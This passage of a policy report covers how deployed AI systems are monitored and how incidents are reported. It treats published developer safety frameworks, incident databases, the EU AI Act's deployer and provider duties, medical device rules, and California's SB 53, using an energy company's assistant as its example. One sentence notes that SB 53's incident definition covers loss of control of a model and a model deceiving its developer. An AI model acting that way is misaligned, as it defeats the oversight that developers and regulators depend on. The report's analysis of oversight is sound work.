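Rao and colleagues did not rank the barriers or test how much each one matters, so we can't tell from their list whether more money or better standards would help most.

One participant asked how anyone could trust a company's monitoring of itself. Kim and colleagues favour outside assessors for this reason, and want them to examine how an organisation makes decisions as well as what its system produces. An assessor at the energy company could pick five past alarms and check who received each one, how long that person took to act and whether the fix worked.

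### Published policies and incident databases

Large AI developers have far more staff for this than an energy company, but their published plans vary widely. Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety and security frameworks of 11 developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Six explicitly described channels for reporting problems. Six clearly described monitoring their models' outputs, while the other five were vague about it. About half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. OpenAI's framework cites a plan for monitoring and incident response but gives no operational details.

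These results cover only published documents, and Sidhu and colleagues stress that the public frameworks do not reflect everything companies do internally. A developer may have a well-rehearsed response team that it never describes in public, or an impressive policy that its staff ignore under pressure. Before signing a contract, the energy company should ask the supplier for its response plan and an account of the last time it used the plan.

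Public databases also collect incidents, but their definitions of an incident differ. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and near harm, and accepts reports from the public. The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, relies on media reports, and its definition requires actual harm. If an AI system gave false advice about a power cut and the engineers then cancelled the cut, the case could qualify for the first database but would not meet the OECD's definition.

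A participant in the NIST workshops observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Incident databases are therefore unsuitable for calculating rates and likely to miss small losses spread over many people. They are more useful for drawing up a company's list of hazards. The energy company's analysts might find a hazard they had overlooked by spending half an hour reading about incidents with other firms' chatbots. Aviation and other high-risk industries also collect reports of near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

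### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its main monitoring duties on those who provide or deploy high-risk systems. A provider is generally the organisation that develops a system or has it developed, so it is usually the supplier. Three articles matter most here:

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months. Suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a risk |
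| 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, under a written plan |
| 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to the national authority |

The Act defines serious incidents to include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. The definition does not cover near misses. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the provider has 2 days to report an infrastructure disruption of this kind, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately.

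The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act to delay its rules on high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the rule on high-risk uses, such as recruitment and access to essential services, now applies from 2 December 2027. The rule on AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, applies from 2 August 2028. These rules determine which systems are high-risk, so Articles 26, 72 and 73 will have little practical effect before then. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that late technical standards and late national arrangements had made compliance harder than expected. Participants in the NIST workshops had also raised the lack of standards as a problem.

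The energy company's assistant would probably not be high-risk if it only answered questions about bills. The Commission's draft guidelines take a similar view of most smart-home appliances whose failure would cause discomfort or higher energy bills. An assistant that gives advice about power cuts is harder to classify. Under the amended text, published in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems used solely for user assistance unrelated to safety are not safety components, but systems whose failure would endanger health and safety are safety components. A lawyer would need to assess whether a customer-service assistant could count as a safety component of the electricity supply.

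A deployer can also become a provider by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. If the energy company had its assistant assess customers' creditworthiness before offering them payment plans, it might take on the provider's duties under Articles 72 and 73. The original supplier would normally have to tell the company about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, but not if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The company should therefore check for such a clause before it adds the new task.

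Two other changes affect companies whose systems are not high-risk. All deployers must take measures to help their staff understand AI, although they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. In exceptional cases, they may also process sensitive data, such as health records, to detect biases that are likely to endanger people. They must meet strict conditions, which include proving that other data would not be sufficient and deleting the sensitive data afterwards. This could help the energy company compare the assistant's errors for customers with and without medical equipment.

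The reporting rules have a gap where harm builds up across several systems. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one event. They point to Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other and prices rose without any explicit agreement. In such a case, no single supplier's records would contain an obvious failure.

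### A regime that already works this way

Medical device manufacturers have a more mature set of duties. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, requires them to monitor their products in use and to report serious incidents within time limits similar to those in the AI Act. It covers software that qualifies as a medical device, including AI.

The regulation also requires a manufacturer to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if the increase could change the balance of the device's benefits and risks. The manufacturer must set out in advance how it will identify such an increase and over what period, much as the energy company chose its threshold of six cases a month before the figures came in. Article 73 of the AI Act has no such rule because it deals only with serious incidents.

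The duty to report trends doesn't remove the statistical limits on detecting them. A manufacturer with two incidents a month would find it as hard to detect a doubled rate as the energy company would. The manufacturer also depends on hospitals and patients to report incidents, because most happen where it can't see them.

### Duties on frontier developers

Some of the most prominent new laws don't apply to ordinary deployers. California's SB 53 covers frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the definition as covering deaths or injuries from stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) or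 from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition.

If the energy company's assistant gave one household wrong advice about a power cut and someone died as a result, that would almost certainly not be a critical safety incident under either law. A company that buys its model from a regulated developer should not assume that the developer's legal duties cover harm to the company's customers.

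In Europe, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a code of practice that includes a commitment to define who manages risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that signatories must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code also requires them to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

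The energy company has no duty to follow this code, but the code's division of responsibilities would suit it. The board could oversee the risk, and the head of services for vulnerable customers could be responsible for the measure of wrong disconnection advice. A data team would produce the monthly count, and someone independent of all three would check whether the count was right and whether anyone had acted on it.
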